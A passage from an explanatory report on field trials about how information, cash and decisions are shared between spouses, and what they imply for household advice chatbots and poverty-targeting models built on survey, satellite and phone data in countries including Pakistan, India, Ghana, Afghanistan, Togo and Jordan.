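Informing both spouses avoids relying on either to pass the message on, but it also means that neither can choose how to tell the other. Anderberg, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping the Peace while Getting Your Way*, argue that this can make conflict more likely. They studied a campaign against child marriage in Pakistan, where parents weigh the benefits of letting a daughter marry later against the disapproval of neighbours. Mothers were generally more concerned about disapproval than fathers were.

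In their model, a conversation between parents is an attempt at persuasion. Suppose that waiting brings a benefit worth 1, such as a better-educated husband for the daughter, with a probability of either 80% or 20%. The parents at first think the two probabilities are equally likely, so they expect a benefit of 0.5. The father puts the harm from disapproval at 0.4 and the mother puts it at 0.9. He favours waiting but would change his mind if he learned that the probability was 20%. She opposes waiting in either case.

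Now suppose the true probability is 80%. If both parents learn this, he wants to wait, she doesn't, and they disagree. If only the mother learns it, she can play it down. Her best strategy is to report a true 80% honestly only half the time and otherwise say 20%. The father knows that she may do this. When she says 20%, he works out that there is still one chance in three that the truth is 80%. His expected benefit from waiting is then

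1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4.

This is no more than the cost he sees, so he gives way. The parents now disagree half as often as they would if both knew the truth, but only because she has sometimes misled him. Under the model's assumptions, disagreements raise the risk of violence.

In 2019, local organisations showed a ten-minute film of a street play in villages in Sindh and Punjab provinces, followed by group discussions. The researchers had randomly divided 177 villages into four groups, in which the organisers invited only women, only men, both, or nobody. Where they invited both, men and women generally attended separately at the same time, and each knew that the other was watching. The analysis covers about 840 households with an adolescent daughter.

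The next table shows results 6 and 18 months later. The first row gives the rates in villages without the film, and the other rows give differences from those rates in percentage points. Violence means physical violence that the mother reported from her husband in the previous three months. The marriage columns give the share of girls who married in a year while still under 18.

| Who attended | Violence, 6 months | Violence, 18 months | Child marriage, 6 months | Child marriage, 18 months |
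|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Women only | +1.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| Men only | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| Both | +2.8 | +2.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |

Violence was most common where both parents had attended, at 3.6 percentage points higher than in the men-only villages after 6 months and 3.5 points higher after 18 months. But no group differed significantly from the villages without the film, and the difference between the villages where both parents attended and the women-only villages could also be due to chance. These percentages are based on very few women. In the comparison group, 2.4% of the 207 mothers is five women.

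The results also support the persuasion model less clearly than they seem to. If fathers worry less about disapproval, as in the example, the basic model predicts that conflict after good news about waiting will be lowest when only mothers know the news, and the same whether only fathers or both parents know it. But the clearest difference in the data is between those last two groups. To explain it, Anderberg and colleagues have to allow for families in which the father worries more.

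The trial is therefore a reason to watch for harm when informing both spouses, but it can't show how much harm to expect. It also found a benefit. By 18 months, child marriage was less common where both parents had attended than where nobody had, though the evidence for this is modest.

Information also seems to have spread further than it did in Lusaka. In villages where the film wasn't shown, 57% of mothers expected a daughter who married at 18 to find a husband with secondary education. That share was about 10 percentage points higher in all three groups shown the film, including the one where only fathers attended. Mothers may have heard about the film from neighbours as well as from their husbands.

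### From a meeting or video to a chatbot

The researchers used people, videos and fixed pieces of evidence rather than an AI adviser, so the size of the effects may not carry over. But a chatbot's makers face the same choice of whom to inform, and the trials don't support one answer for every topic. Husbands in Lusaka learned about the risks of pregnancy only by hearing about them directly. In Uganda, women's own harvests improved only when women watched the videos alone.

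The safest lesson is that a delivery log does not show who in a household has the information. If the chatbot sends a warning about goat disease to Rashid's number, its makers can't assume that Nasreen, who feeds the goats, has heard it. Sending it to her may not be enough if Rashid has to pay for the medicine.

A chatbot could try to solve this by passing messages between them. This might not work, because husbands in the Chennai game discounted their wives' evidence even when a neutral experimenter reported it. But the experimenter always said whose evidence it was. A chatbot could tell Rashid that a goat has stopped eating without saying that Nasreen noticed, and none of the five studies tested whether this would make him more likely to act. It might work for a sick goat, but if Nasreen had asked about contraception in confidence, even an unattributed message could reveal what she had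 asked.

The chatbot could also ask the couple to decide together, for instance by switching on the phone's loudspeaker. The equal weights in the joint guesses make this promising when both spouses want the same thing, such as a healthy goat, but it is riskier when they don't. In one Indian trial, telling couples together about a job for the wife reduced the number of women who took it. The chatbot may not be able to tell from one message on a shared phone whether the spouses want the same thing.

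The Lusaka organisers taught husbands and wives in separate rooms, but a chatbot on a shared phone may keep both spouses' questions in one history. Rashid could read Nasreen's questions that evening, or ask the chatbot himself whether what she told him was true. If he could check easily, he might find her warnings more credible, but she would no longer be able to choose what to tell him and when.

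Unlike a ten-minute video, a chatbot can also answer objections and return to a subject every week. This might help a reluctant spouse understand the advice, or it might keep giving arguments to whoever uses the phone most. A direct test would randomly assign households to have the chatbot talk to the husband, the wife or both, then interview each spouse privately about what they learned, what the family did and whether the advice caused trouble at home.

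## Experiments that change who is paid or who takes part in the decision

Telling Nasreen which medicine her goat needs doesn't give her the money to buy it. Some programmes therefore pay women directly, and others bring husbands and wives together to decide. Researchers have tested both approaches by randomly choosing which spouse receives the money or whether the second spouse takes part.

### Does it matter which spouse receives the money?

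Morocco's education ministry varied the recipient when it piloted payments to poor rural families with school-age children. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2015) studied about 320 school catchment areas. The ministry paid fathers in some, mothers in others and nobody in the rest. Families received 60 to 100 dirhams (about $8 to $13) a month for each child, or around 5% of an average household's spending in total. After two years, 74% of children attended school in areas without payments. Where the ministry paid parents without requiring attendance, about 81% did, whether the money went to fathers or mothers. The trial could have detected a gap of 1.7 percentage points between fathers' and mothers' areas, so it is good evidence that the recipient's sex made little difference to schooling.

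It is weaker evidence about control of money, because a mother named as recipient did not always have the cash to herself. Of these mothers, 33% usually collected the cash alone, compared with 70% of the fathers named as recipients. Another 14% went with their husbands and 40% with someone else from the household. Benhassine and colleagues therefore consider the similar results for mothers and fathers unsurprising, although they add that women often help decide what to buy for the home and children.

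In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly sent poor households much larger sums with no conditions. Most received $404 and some received $1,525, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Where a couple lived together, either the husband or the wife was chosen at random to receive the money. The transfers raised household spending by about $36 a month, and the estimated difference between paying wives and paying husbands was only $2. But Almås, Somville and Vandewalle (2020), in *The Effect of Gender-Targeted Transfers*, point out that the true difference could easily have been $15 in either direction, or about 40% of the gain. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about $29 or more.

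Outcomes other than spending also matter. Haushofer and Shapiro, who evaluated the Kenyan transfers, report in *Income Changes and Intimate Partner Violence* that physical violence against women fell whichever spouse received the money, but sexual violence fell only when the woman received it. A fall in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ, but a programme that looked only at household budgets could not have detected this pattern.

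Almås and colleagues designed their own trial, in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh, to detect small differences. They randomly chose a man or a woman from each of 531 households and interviewed that person up to 17 times over 24 weeks about what the household earned, spent and saved. After each interview they paid the person 150 rupees (about $2), roughly half of what a household spent on food in a week. Total spending, saving, income and the nutritional content of food were similar whether a man or a woman received the money. But households with a female recipient spent more on women's goods such as saris and hair oil, and female recipients had more say in decisions than the wives of male recipients.

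The results are harder to interpret because the person who received the money also answered the questions. A woman may remember buying hair oil better than her husband does, and wives in several countries report having more say in decisions than their husbands report them having. Male and female respondents already gave different answers about who made decisions before the payments began. Almås and colleagues adjust for these earlier answers, which should remove most of any constant difference in how men and women reply. Interviewing both spouses would have been a stronger check.

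North Macedonia paid either the mother or the father if a child attended secondary school. According to Almås and colleagues, Armand and co-authors reported in 2020 that households spent a moderately larger share of their budget on food when the mother received the money. At low levels of spending, they also ate a more nutritious diet.

| Trial | Payment | Result of paying a woman instead of a man |
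|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $404 or $1,525 per household, no conditions | No clear difference in spending, but the trial could have missed a large one |
| Morocco | $8 to $13 a month per child, for schooling | Almost no difference in school attendance |
| Chhattisgarh, India | 150 rupees per weekly interview, no conditions | Similar household totals, more spending on women's goods, more reported say for women |
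| North Macedonia | Conditional on a child attending secondary school | A moderately larger share of spending on food |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Kenyan trial is too imprecise to contradict any of the others. The Moroccan trial measured schooling, which both parents may have wanted, and if they agreed, giving one of them more power would not change the outcome. A payment that a ministry labels as help with schooling might also bring parents' views closer together.

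The Indian result depends on how finely one sorts the spending. Suppose that paying Nasreen instead of Rashid leads the family to spend 500 rupees more on her clothes and 500 less on his. The household's clothing total stays the same, so an AI system trained on totals would predict the same spending whoever was paid. A shift from clothes to food would change the totals, as it did in North Macedonia. It is unclear why food spending shifted there but not in Chhattisgarh, since the countries, the conditions and the ages of the children all differed.

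### Private choices and visible ones

A payment in Nasreen's name gives her less control if Rashid can see it and ask for it. Nava Ashraf tested the effect of visibility in an experiment in the Philippines, published in 2009. Married people received money and chose to save it in their own account, save it in their spouse's account, or commit it to purchases. Some chose privately, some knew that their spouse would find out, and some had to talk to their spouse first.

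When the choice was private, husbands tended to put the money in their own accounts. When their wives would find out, they tended to commit it to spending on themselves, which left nothing for their wives to redirect. When the couple had to discuss the choice first, husbands tended to put the money in their wives' accounts. Women whose husbands managed the savings behaved in much the same way, so the pattern had more to do with control of the money than with sex. Letting a spouse see a decision and asking the couple to discuss it had different effects, although a software designer might describe both as "transparency".

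In a trial in Zambia that Ashraf, Erica Field and Jean Lee published in 2014, married women received a voucher for contraception either alone or with their husbands present. Women who received it with their husbands were less likely to seek family planning services and more likely to give birth afterward. Those who received it alone more often chose methods that are hard for a husband to notice. But they reported lower well-being, so secrecy seems to have harmed even the women who used it.

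*Coupling Labor Supply Decisions* (Lowe and McKelway, 2025) cites both experiments as evidence that spouses withhold information from each other. If so, a husband who doesn't want his wife to work might never tell her about a job she could take. The obvious remedy is to tell both spouses about the job, and perhaps to get them to discuss it.

### A job offer for the wife

Lowe and McKelway tested this remedy with 495 couples in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, where a carpet manufacturer was recruiting women as weavers. The job began with four months of paid training and took place in an all-female centre in the couple's village. Only 13% of the wives had worked for income in the previous three months. More than half of the couples disagreed about whether weaving was appropriate for women, and the wife was usually more in favour.

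A woman could enrol only with a ticket printed for her, and the researchers randomly chose whether to give it to her or to her husband. They also randomly chose what the other spouse would hear. In one group, the other spouse heard nothing. In the second, a surveyor told that spouse about the ticket separately. In the third, the couple heard about the job together, and two surveyors encouraged them to discuss it for three minutes.

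A spouse could hide the ticket because the researchers had printed none for a tenth of eligible couples and told ticket holders that some people would take the survey without getting one. To enrol, the wife had to come to the centre with her husband about five days later.

Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 70 specialists on household decisions to predict them. The table shows the average forecasts and the actual results as percentage-point differences from couples in which the other spouse heard nothing. In that group, 18% of wives enrolled.

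| What the other spouse received | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +5.5 | −4 |
| Information and a joint discussion | +11.6 | −10 |

The 4-point drop could be due to chance, but the 10-point drop probably wasn't. Discussion also did about 6 points worse than information alone, though the evidence for that gap is weaker. Whether the husband or the wife held the ticket made no clear difference. About half of the women who enrolled dropped out within a month, but discussion still lowered the number who remained.

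Few of the specialists surveyed had expected this result. Most (90%) thought that informing the other spouse would raise enrolment, and 86% thought that discussion would raise it further. They expected 2.7 of their seven forecasts to fall within 5 points of the actual result, but on average only 1.1 did. People who knew the area did little better. The researchers asked 241 weavers at the same company's centres to rank three ways of recruiting women, and 68% put a joint discussion first. A designer who relied on experts or local focus groups would probably have made the same mistake.

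Informing the other spouses seems to have achieved little because most of them found out anyway. When a surveyor told only the ticket holder, 72% of the other spouses knew about the ticket a week or so later. Informing them directly raised that share by 10 percentage points but didn't raise enrolment, so the ticket holders who kept quiet were probably in couples that would have turned the job down regardless. In the Zambian trial on the risks of childbirth, by contrast, husbands learned nothing from their informed wives. A ticket is easier to prove than a medical risk, and a full-time job is hard to hide for long.

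### Joint decisions as mutual vetoes

The researchers had expected discussion to help because they thought of marriage as bargaining. Suppose the job is worth 10 to Nasreen but would leave Rashid 4 worse off, perhaps because the neighbours will gossip. If she gives him 5 of her gain, she is 5 better off and he is 1 better off. A conversation that leads couples to a deal like this should raise enrolment.

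Lowe and McKelway suggest a different model to explain what they found. In their model, the wife enrols only if neither spouse says no, and a spouse can feel uncomfortable saying no because it is disagreeable. The spouse who holds the ticket feels entitled to decide and can refuse without this discomfort. The other spouse can refuse too, but it feels like interfering.

Suppose Nasreen holds the ticket and Rashid would lose 6 by interfering. He would lose only 4 if she works, so he lets her enrol. Then a surveyor asks them to decide together. Rashid now feels he has a right to an opinion and no longer loses anything by refusing, so he refuses. If Rashid holds the ticket instead, he refuses with or without a discussion. The discussion also gives Nasreen the right to refuse, but she wants the job, so she doesn't use it. In this model, a discussion can reduce enrolment but never increase it.

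The model implies that involving the other spouse should lower enrolment only when the ticket holder is the more eager of the two. Consistent with this, information and discussion each reduced enrolment among those couples but had no clear effect among the rest. When the other spouse was told nothing, couples who disagreed were 8 to 12 points more likely to enrol if the more supportive spouse received the ticket, though this estimate is imprecise. This difference disappeared when the researchers involved both spouses.

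Other results fit the model less well. If discussion strengthened the veto more than information did, it should have had a larger negative effect where the other spouse was opposed, but the two had similar effects there. Couples in these groups also did not say that the other spouse had more influence over the decision. The trial also made refusing unusually easy, because a husband only had to stay at home on enrolment day. Lowe and McKelway call their evidence for the model suggestive.

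The researchers could not rule out several other explanations. A wife who wanted the job may have had no time to prepare her case, or may have preferred to wait until her husband was in a good mood. The surveyors' presence may have reminded couples that neighbours disapprove of women working. Open quarrels are a less likely cause, since the surveyors described none of the conversations as argumentative. But the surveyors judged that the husband talked most in 39% of the conversations and the wife in only 12%.

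Two other trials point the same way. Lowe and McKelway describe one by Joshua Dean and Seema Jayachandran in which a surveyor guided a conversation between female teachers in India and their families about the women's work. The share of teachers who kept their jobs was about 6 percentage points lower in the group that had these conversations, but with only 171 teachers in the trial, the difference could be due to chance. Lowe and McKelway also cite a trial by Gazeaud and co-authors in which financial training helped women less when their husbands could attend.

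These results don't prove that discussion made couples worse off. Lower enrolment was bad for an organisation that wanted more women in work, but some of the couples may have had good reasons to refuse. Even in the veto model, discussion could help or hurt the household as a whole, because couples who don't discuss the job also make bad decisions. Nasreen would lose 10 when Rashid refuses a job that would leave him 4 worse off, but a wife whose husband pushes her into work she dislikes could gain from having a veto.

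### Training one spouse to make her case

A later trial with the same carpet company prepared women for the conversation instead of arranging it. In *The Power of Persuasion*, Kala and McKelway (2025) randomly offered communication training to some of 1,540 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh. In six one-hour group sessions, the women learned to describe a disagreement objectively, then say how it made them feel and what they wanted to happen. The examples covered many topics and did not focus on employment. The control group attended similar meetings but played games and filled in surveys.

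Three weeks after the training, the company opened its weaving programme. The training had little effect on applications overall. But among women who had been more interested in working than their husbands were, it raised the application rate by 5.5 percentage points, or about a third. These women's earnings from the programme were higher than the control group's for four months, fell back to the same level during the wedding and farming seasons, and were higher again in months nine and ten.

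The women did not gain more of a final say in household decisions. Their husbands apparently changed their minds, since trained women in this group said their husbands had become more interested in their wives working. The women could be wrong about their husbands' views, but the data on higher earnings come from the company's records.

The two Indian trials suggest that the kind of help matters, though they don't directly compare training with discussion because they took place in different villages and at different times. The three-minute discussion gave both spouses a chance to speak, including a spouse who wanted to say no, while training helped one spouse speak up at a moment she could choose herself.

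It also improved on what women were already doing. About 90% gave input on household decisions, but only half had any final say. When the researchers asked the women how they would try to change their husband's mind, fewer than 15% said they would argue with facts, while over 70% said they would explain why the matter was so important to them. A chatbot that gave Nasreen a list of facts about the job might be offering the kind of argument she is least likely to use.

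### A private channel, a shared one or both

The case for a private channel is strongest when one person can act alone and the consequences fall mainly on her, as with contraception. But the channel has to be private in practice. In Morocco, many mothers were the named recipients, but someone else went with them to collect the money. A chatbot that addresses Nasreen by name but keeps her questions in a history that Rashid can open has the same weakness. The Zambian women who received vouchers alone had lower well-being, so the service should also let Nasreen tell Rashid when she wants to, rather than assume she wants secrecy.

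Some decisions can't stay private because they need the other spouse's money or consent. Even then, a chatbot doesn't have to start the conversation. Most ticket holders in Uttar Pradesh told their spouses unprompted, and they could choose when and how. If the chatbot learns of a job for Nasreen, it could tell her first and offer to explain it to Rashid when she asks. It should not read the job offer aloud to both of them and wait for an answer.

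In the veto model, requiring both spouses to approve what the chatbot does on a shared account favours whoever prefers things as they are, though many designers would see it as the fairest rule. Nasreen can stop Rashid from listing for sale the goats whose milk money she depends on, but Rashid can also block her job application and keep her at home. The rule makes sense for a sale that would take something from one spouse and is hard to undo. It makes much less sense for a woman's own health care or training.

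Not everyone wants to make the decision that a designer gives them. *Female Empowerment and the Intrinsic Demand for Agency* (2022) points out that standard economic models assume people care only about outcomes. In its experiment in Nigeria, wives preferred to leave budget decisions to their husbands even when this cost them money and their husbands would never know. Husbands preferred to decide. A wife might defer because she trusts her husband, or because years of marriage have taught her to. An adviser that always insists on her answer ignores the possibility that she trusts him, but if it always accepts her silence, it ignores the possibility that she has learned to defer.

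A system with both channels could help Nasreen prepare in private and then, at her request, explain the job offer to the couple together. No trial described here tested that combination, with or without a chatbot. Such a system also raises a problem that the communication training avoided by teaching only the wives. If Rashid later uses the same phone to ask how to talk Nasreen out of the job, the chatbot will be coaching both sides. Its makers have to decide beforehand whether it should help him as readily as it helped her, and whether it may use anything she told it when it answers him.

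## Tests of targeting models trained on household data

In the trials of cash payments, researchers chose the recipients by lottery, but most aid programmes try to pay the poorest families. Governments in poor countries seldom have reliable income records, so many use a model to estimate who is poor. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) reports that cash transfer programmes reached 1.36 billion people in 2020 and that many select households with a proxy means test.

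### From a survey to a payment

A proxy means test takes two rounds of questions. In the first, enumerators ask a few thousand households in detail what they consumed, along with a short list of questions about traits such as the roof, the livestock and the household head's schooling. A statistician fits a model that predicts consumption from the short list. In the second round, enumerators ask many more households only the short list. The model estimates what each household consumes, and the programme pays those with the lowest estimates until the budget runs out. Some newer systems replace the short list with phone records.

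At every step, one member can stand in for the others:

| Step | What happens | Where one member stands in for all |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Enumerators record a household's consumption, and analysts divide it by the number of members | One respondent reports for everybody, and everybody gets the same figure |
| Features | The model receives answers to the short list, or phone logs | The head's schooling or one person's calls describe the household |
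| Cut-off | The programme accepts the households with the lowest estimates | All members qualify or none do |
| Payment | The programme sends money to one named person or phone number | Staff assume that this person will spend it for everybody |

Suppose a formula predicts daily spending per person and adds 5 rupees for each year of the head's schooling. The other traits of Rashid and Nasreen's household add up to 170 rupees. The estimate is 170 + 8 × 5 = 210 rupees if the enumerator names Rashid, who has eight years of schooling, as head, and 170 rupees if the enumerator names Nasreen, who has none. If the programme pays households below 200 rupees, the family qualifies only with Nasreen as head. A formula with many traits depends less on any one of them, but the choice of head could still decide whether a family near the cut-off gets a payment.

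### One respondent's memory as training data

A respondent's limited knowledge can also distort the model itself. *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries* (Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann, 2023) used a survey experiment with about 4,000 households in Tanzania. Some households, chosen at random, kept diaries of what they consumed over two weeks. In the others, a respondent recalled the household's consumption. In the recall group, 44% of households looked poor, compared with 37% in the diary group. Researchers generally consider diaries more accurate.

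Dietrich and colleagues trained one model on the recalled figures and another on the diaries. They tested both on the same 300 households, all of which had kept diaries.

| | Trained on recall | Trained on diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households selected | 93 | 75 |
| Poor households missed | 25 | 43 |
| Other households selected | 66 | 42 |
| Other households left out | 116 | 140 |

The two models classify similar shares of households correctly, 70% and 72%, but the recall model selects 159 households and the diary model 117. With a fixed budget of 117,000 rupees, each selected household would receive 1,000 rupees under the diary model and 736 under the recall model. Poor households would receive 75,000 rupees in total under the diary model and about 68,400 under the recall model. The recall model might still be the better choice if the only aim were to miss as few poor households as possible.

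The loss fell mainly on small households. A respondent in a large household probably knows less about what everyone else consumes, so large households look poorer than they are. The model learns to underestimate consumption per person in large households, so a small household with the same true consumption per person is less likely to be selected.

Dividing by the number of members also affects who looks poor. A household of nine that spends 1,800 rupees a day spends 200 per head, so it looks poorer than a person living alone who spends 300. Some analysts instead divide by the square root of household size, to allow for things that members share. The large household's figure is then 600, and the person living alone looks poorer.

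Better data cost money that could go to recipients. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues put the median cost of a short-list survey at $13 per household, adjusted for local prices, and report that the median register covers only 21% of a country's households. They simulated a programme in Ethiopia that could spend its budget on surveying more households or paying $100 to more of them. A typical programme already had about the right balance if it aimed to reach as many poor households as possible, but it needed to spend more on surveys if it gave extra weight to the very poorest.

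Both versions judge success by the household's consumption per person. Information about how Rashid and Nasreen share their food would therefore have no value in the simulation, however little it cost to collect. A second interview could be worth its cost only if the planner included individuals in the measure of success.

### Ghana: accuracy by the sex of the household head

Researchers also use satellite data to estimate wealth in places that no survey has covered. In *Equitable AI*, Goodman, Nolan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such estimates are equally accurate for households headed by men and by women. They used the 2014 Demographic and Health Survey of Ghana, which covers 11,835 households in 427 small areas called clusters. The survey includes a wealth index based on each household's possessions and housing.

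For each cluster, the researchers averaged the index separately for male-headed and female-headed households. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each set of averages. The inputs were features of the area, including the brightness of lights at night, rainfall and the travel time to the nearest city. The models explained 85% of the variation in wealth between clusters (R²) for male-headed households and 75% for female-headed households.

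Both models used the same kinds of information about the same places, so the averages they had to predict could explain much of the gap. A cluster contained about 19 male-headed households on average but only 9 female-headed ones, so one unusual household shifts the female-headed average much more. When the researchers randomly dropped households until each cluster had equal numbers of both, about half of the gap disappeared, because accuracy fell for male-headed households and hardly changed for female-headed ones.

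Surveying more female-headed households should therefore help, but probably would not close the gap. In another test, cutting the sample from about 28 households of any kind per cluster to 9 lowered R² by only 3–4%. Goodman and colleagues could not explain the other half of the gap and did not rule out a fault in the models.

The wealth index itself may be less accurate for female-headed households. A statistical procedure sets the weight of each possession using the whole sample, in which two-thirds of households had male heads. When the researchers recalculated the weights using only female-headed households, a quarter of these households fell into a lower wealth group than under the standard index. This doesn't prove that the new weights are right, but if the standard index does overstate these households' wealth, a model that predicted the index perfectly would overstate it too.

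These models also predict averages for areas, so a programme could use them to choose villages but not to work out which of two neighbouring families is poorer.

### Women in households headed by men

The Ghana test can't measure accuracy for a woman like Nasreen. It splits the sample by the sex of the household head, so her household counts as male-headed, and she has no wealth score of her own to check a prediction against.

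An earlier technical report on the project, *Evaluating Gender Bias in AI Applications Using Household Survey Data* (Goodman, Nolan and colleagues, 2023), tried other ways to divide the households. One counted a household as female only if no man lived there. This makes it clearer that women control what the household owns, but it leaves just 3,000 households in the female group and excludes every woman who lives with a man, including the female heads of at least 827 households.

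Another version used possessions that are more common in female-headed households. For example, 39% of female-headed households cooked with charcoal, compared with 26% of male-headed ones. Most charcoal users were still male-headed households, about 2,060 against 1,490, because there were many more male-headed households overall. The female group under this version had 6,661 households, of which at least 2,834 must have had a male head. The model was more accurate for this group than for any other female group, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy for women.

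All these methods sort households, so they can't distinguish Rashid from Nasreen, who live in the same one. A proper test would need a wealth figure for each adult, like those researchers obtained in Malawi and Cambodia by interviewing people privately about their own property. Goodman and colleagues (2025) warn that even with detailed surveys, it will be hard to separate what one person owns from what the family uses together.

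### Afghanistan: one member's phone, another member's answers

*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) shows how phone records can end up describing a household, even though they come from individual numbers. The study used surveys from 2015–16 in 80 of the poorest villages in Balkh province, where a government programme was looking for "ultra-poor" families to support.

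A household was classed as ultra-poor if it ranked among the extremely poor in its village's own assessment and met at least three of six criteria. Several criteria concerned particular people (whether the main woman was under 50, whether any man earned an income, and whether school-age children worked for pay), but the label applied to the household as a whole.

The researchers matched 535 households to call detail records from one phone company. They turned the records into 797 measures of behaviour, such as the average length of calls and the number of phone towers used, and trained a model to predict which households were ultra-poor. They compared the model with rankings by assets and by consumption.

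The table gives each method's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows how many of the ultra-poor households each method finds when it selects 27% of all households, the share of the sample that was ultra-poor.

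| Data | AUC | Ultra-poor households found |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 0.68 | 42% |
| Consumption | 0.71 | 45% |
| Assets | 0.73 | 49% |
| All three | 0.78 | 55% |

Phone records did nearly as well as the surveys, though all three methods missed more than half of the ultra-poor when used alone. If a household had several phones, the researchers used the head's. In 17 households where the head had no phone but someone else did, they picked one of the household's phones at random. The head was usually a man, while the household's main woman answered the questions about consumption and assets. The test therefore partly compared men's phone use with women's survey answers.

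Using every phone number associated with the household made the predictions slightly less accurate. The head's phone may carry most of the information about the household's label, or mixing several people's habits may obscure it. The researchers had no separate label for wives, so the result doesn't show that a wife's phone is a poor guide to her own circumstances.

The phone records were also poor at predicting consumption and assets directly. Aiken and colleagues suspect that the households were too similar, since even the better-off families in these villages were quite poor. The mismatch between the man's phone and the woman's answers could also explain the result. Earlier work in Rwanda predicted wealth much better, but it used a national sample of phone owners and measured each owner's wealth individually. The Afghan study can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the man's phone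 with the woman's phone in the same households would directly test whether the mismatch matters.

How a programme treats families without phones can matter more than the model. Aiken and colleagues added 472 such households and adjusted the sample to match phone ownership in the villages. The AUC stayed at 0.68 when households without phones were ranked first, but fell to 0.51, almost the same as guessing, when they were ranked last. Ranking them first gives families a reason to hide their phones. Neither rule helps a woman without a phone whose husband owns one, because her household counts as having a phone.

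### Togo: a wife's voter card on her husband's phone

Governments soon adopted phone-based targeting. Togo built a cash programme on the methods from the Afghan study, and programmes in Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan also used phone data to direct payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its main attractions are speed and low cost. Aiken and colleagues estimate in the Afghan study that a proxy means test costs about $4 per household, while screening one more household from existing phone records costs almost nothing, unless staff visit people to ask for consent.

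Togo's programme, which the government ran with GiveDirectly from November 2020, selected people by where they lived and their estimated wealth. Applicants registered by phone with a voter ID, and each SIM card could register only one ID. Women received 8,170 CFA francs a month (about $14) and men 7,000 (about $12).

Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2021), in *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, checked how well a SIM card identifies a person. During October 2020, just before the programme began, 22% of the country's SIM cards appeared in more than one SIM slot, and 7% of slots held more than one SIM. They treat both as signs of sharing.

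These signs are indirect. Somebody who moves a SIM to a new phone looks like a sharer, while a couple who pass one phone back and forth without changing the SIM do not. The researchers believe they missed far more sharing than they wrongly counted. Rashid and Nasreen's arrangement would not show up in such data.

Women seem to share devices more than men do. After adjusting for how much people used their phones, the researchers found that SIM slots linked to women were 1.8 percentage points (about 17%) more likely to hold several SIMs, but they found no such difference for the SIM cards themselves. However, they counted a phone as linked to a woman if somebody had used it to register a woman's voter ID, and the phone was not always hers.

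According to the researchers' field observations, when a household had only one phone, the man commonly owned it and registered his wife's voter ID on it. Women received a higher payment, which gave him a reason to do this. If Rashid did this in Togo, the programme would estimate wealth from a phone he mostly uses, record Nasreen as the beneficiary and send the money to his SIM. A report on the programme would include her among the women reached, even though it would depend on Rashid whether she received any of the money.

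The payments also changed the data. The programme randomly chose who would be paid first. By January 2021, SIM cards in the group already receiving money were 1.9 percentage points more likely to show signs of sharing than those in the group still waiting. A model trained on calls from before the programme might therefore make errors on calls made afterwards.

The Togo researchers suggest helping people who share a phone to buy their own SIM cards, which cost much less than handsets. Nasreen would then have her own call history and payment. Other users of the handset could still take her money, so the researchers also call for private areas within payment apps.

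### Scores that decide who gets paid

*How Flawed Policies Lead to Flawed Technology* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) describes Takaful, a World Bank-financed programme in Jordan that uses each household's score to decide whether its members receive cash. The government first checks basic conditions, such as whether the head of the household is a Jordanian citizen living below the poverty line. An algorithm then estimates each remaining household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, and the government pays the households ranked poorest. The indicators include household size, livestock, electricity use and whether the head is a man or a woman (Toh and Braunschweiger, *Jordan*, 2023).

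Household size can be a biased measure of need. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a Jordanian man can pass his citizenship to a foreign wife, but a Jordanian woman can't pass hers to a foreign husband. She also can't pass it to their children, according to The New Arab. If two couples each have one Jordanian spouse and three children, and only citizens count, the Jordanian husband's household could have five members and the Jordanian wife's only one. The smaller number makes her less likely to receive aid, although both households have five people to feed.

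The New Arab also reports that Human Rights Watch alleges the programme automatically treats the man as head of the household and pays him. That can't be true of every household if the programme uses the head's sex as an indicator, but it may well be true of most couples.

Nobody outside the programme can calculate how much these features matter. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) relied on 70 interviews because the government and the World Bank had not published the indicators' weights or full data on the decisions. Such secrecy is common. Dietrich and colleagues found ten public cash programmes in East Africa that used proxy means tests, but only one full set of published weights.

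The Indian state of Haryana uses a simpler rule, which anyone can check. Its family-ID authority uses a register of families to list the people eligible for an old-age allowance. Under a notice in the Haryana Government Gazette (2022), a person aged 60 or over qualifies only if their and their spouse's combined income is at most 200,000 rupees a year. A woman of 65 with no income does not qualify if the register lists her husband's income as 210,000 rupees, whether or not he gives her any of it.

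Errors in the register can stop payments too. According to an official reply in the Haryana Legislative Assembly (2023), the state discontinued 104,655 pensions of various kinds on the basis of family-ID data between the start of 2022 and mid-February 2023. It restored 67,614 of them (65%) after rechecking. The reply doesn't give the number of people who lost a pension because of a relative's income.

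Arora reports in *Karnal* that as many as 3,000 people in one district were trying to get old-age and widows' pensions restored, and that some blamed a register entry that put their family's income above 200,000 rupees. If they are right, the register was counting more than a couple's income, and a widow could lose her pension because of her son's wages.

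## Usage records and surveys of farm advice services

A farm advice service's logs rarely show which member of a household used it, even when they record to the second how long someone listened. The service may contact a household every week and keep a record each time, which makes its logs look like a better source than a one-off survey on who in the family uses it.

### What a call log contains

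Precision Development (PxD), a nonprofit, builds phone-based advice services with governments. One of these, Ama Krushi in the Indian state of Odisha, sends farmers a recorded voice message each week. It had reached over 6.8 million farmers by 2024. Harigaya and Zhu (2025) describe its records in *Customized Agricultural Advisory Services for Smallholder Farmers in India*. Farmers register by answering about ten questions on subjects such as gender, age, schooling, crops and land. The platform then stores the topic, length and time of every call, whether anyone picked up, and how long they stayed on the line.

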